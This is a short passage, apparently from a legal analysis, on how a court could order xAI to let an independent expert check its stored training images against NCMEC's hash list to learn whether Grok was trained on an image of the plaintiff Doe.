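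The court could order xAI to let an independent expert compare its stored training images with NCMEC's hash list. A confirmed match would show that the collection held an image of Doe, and training logs might show whether Grok trained on it. Finding no match would be less conclusive, particularly if xAI had deleted some of the images it used.
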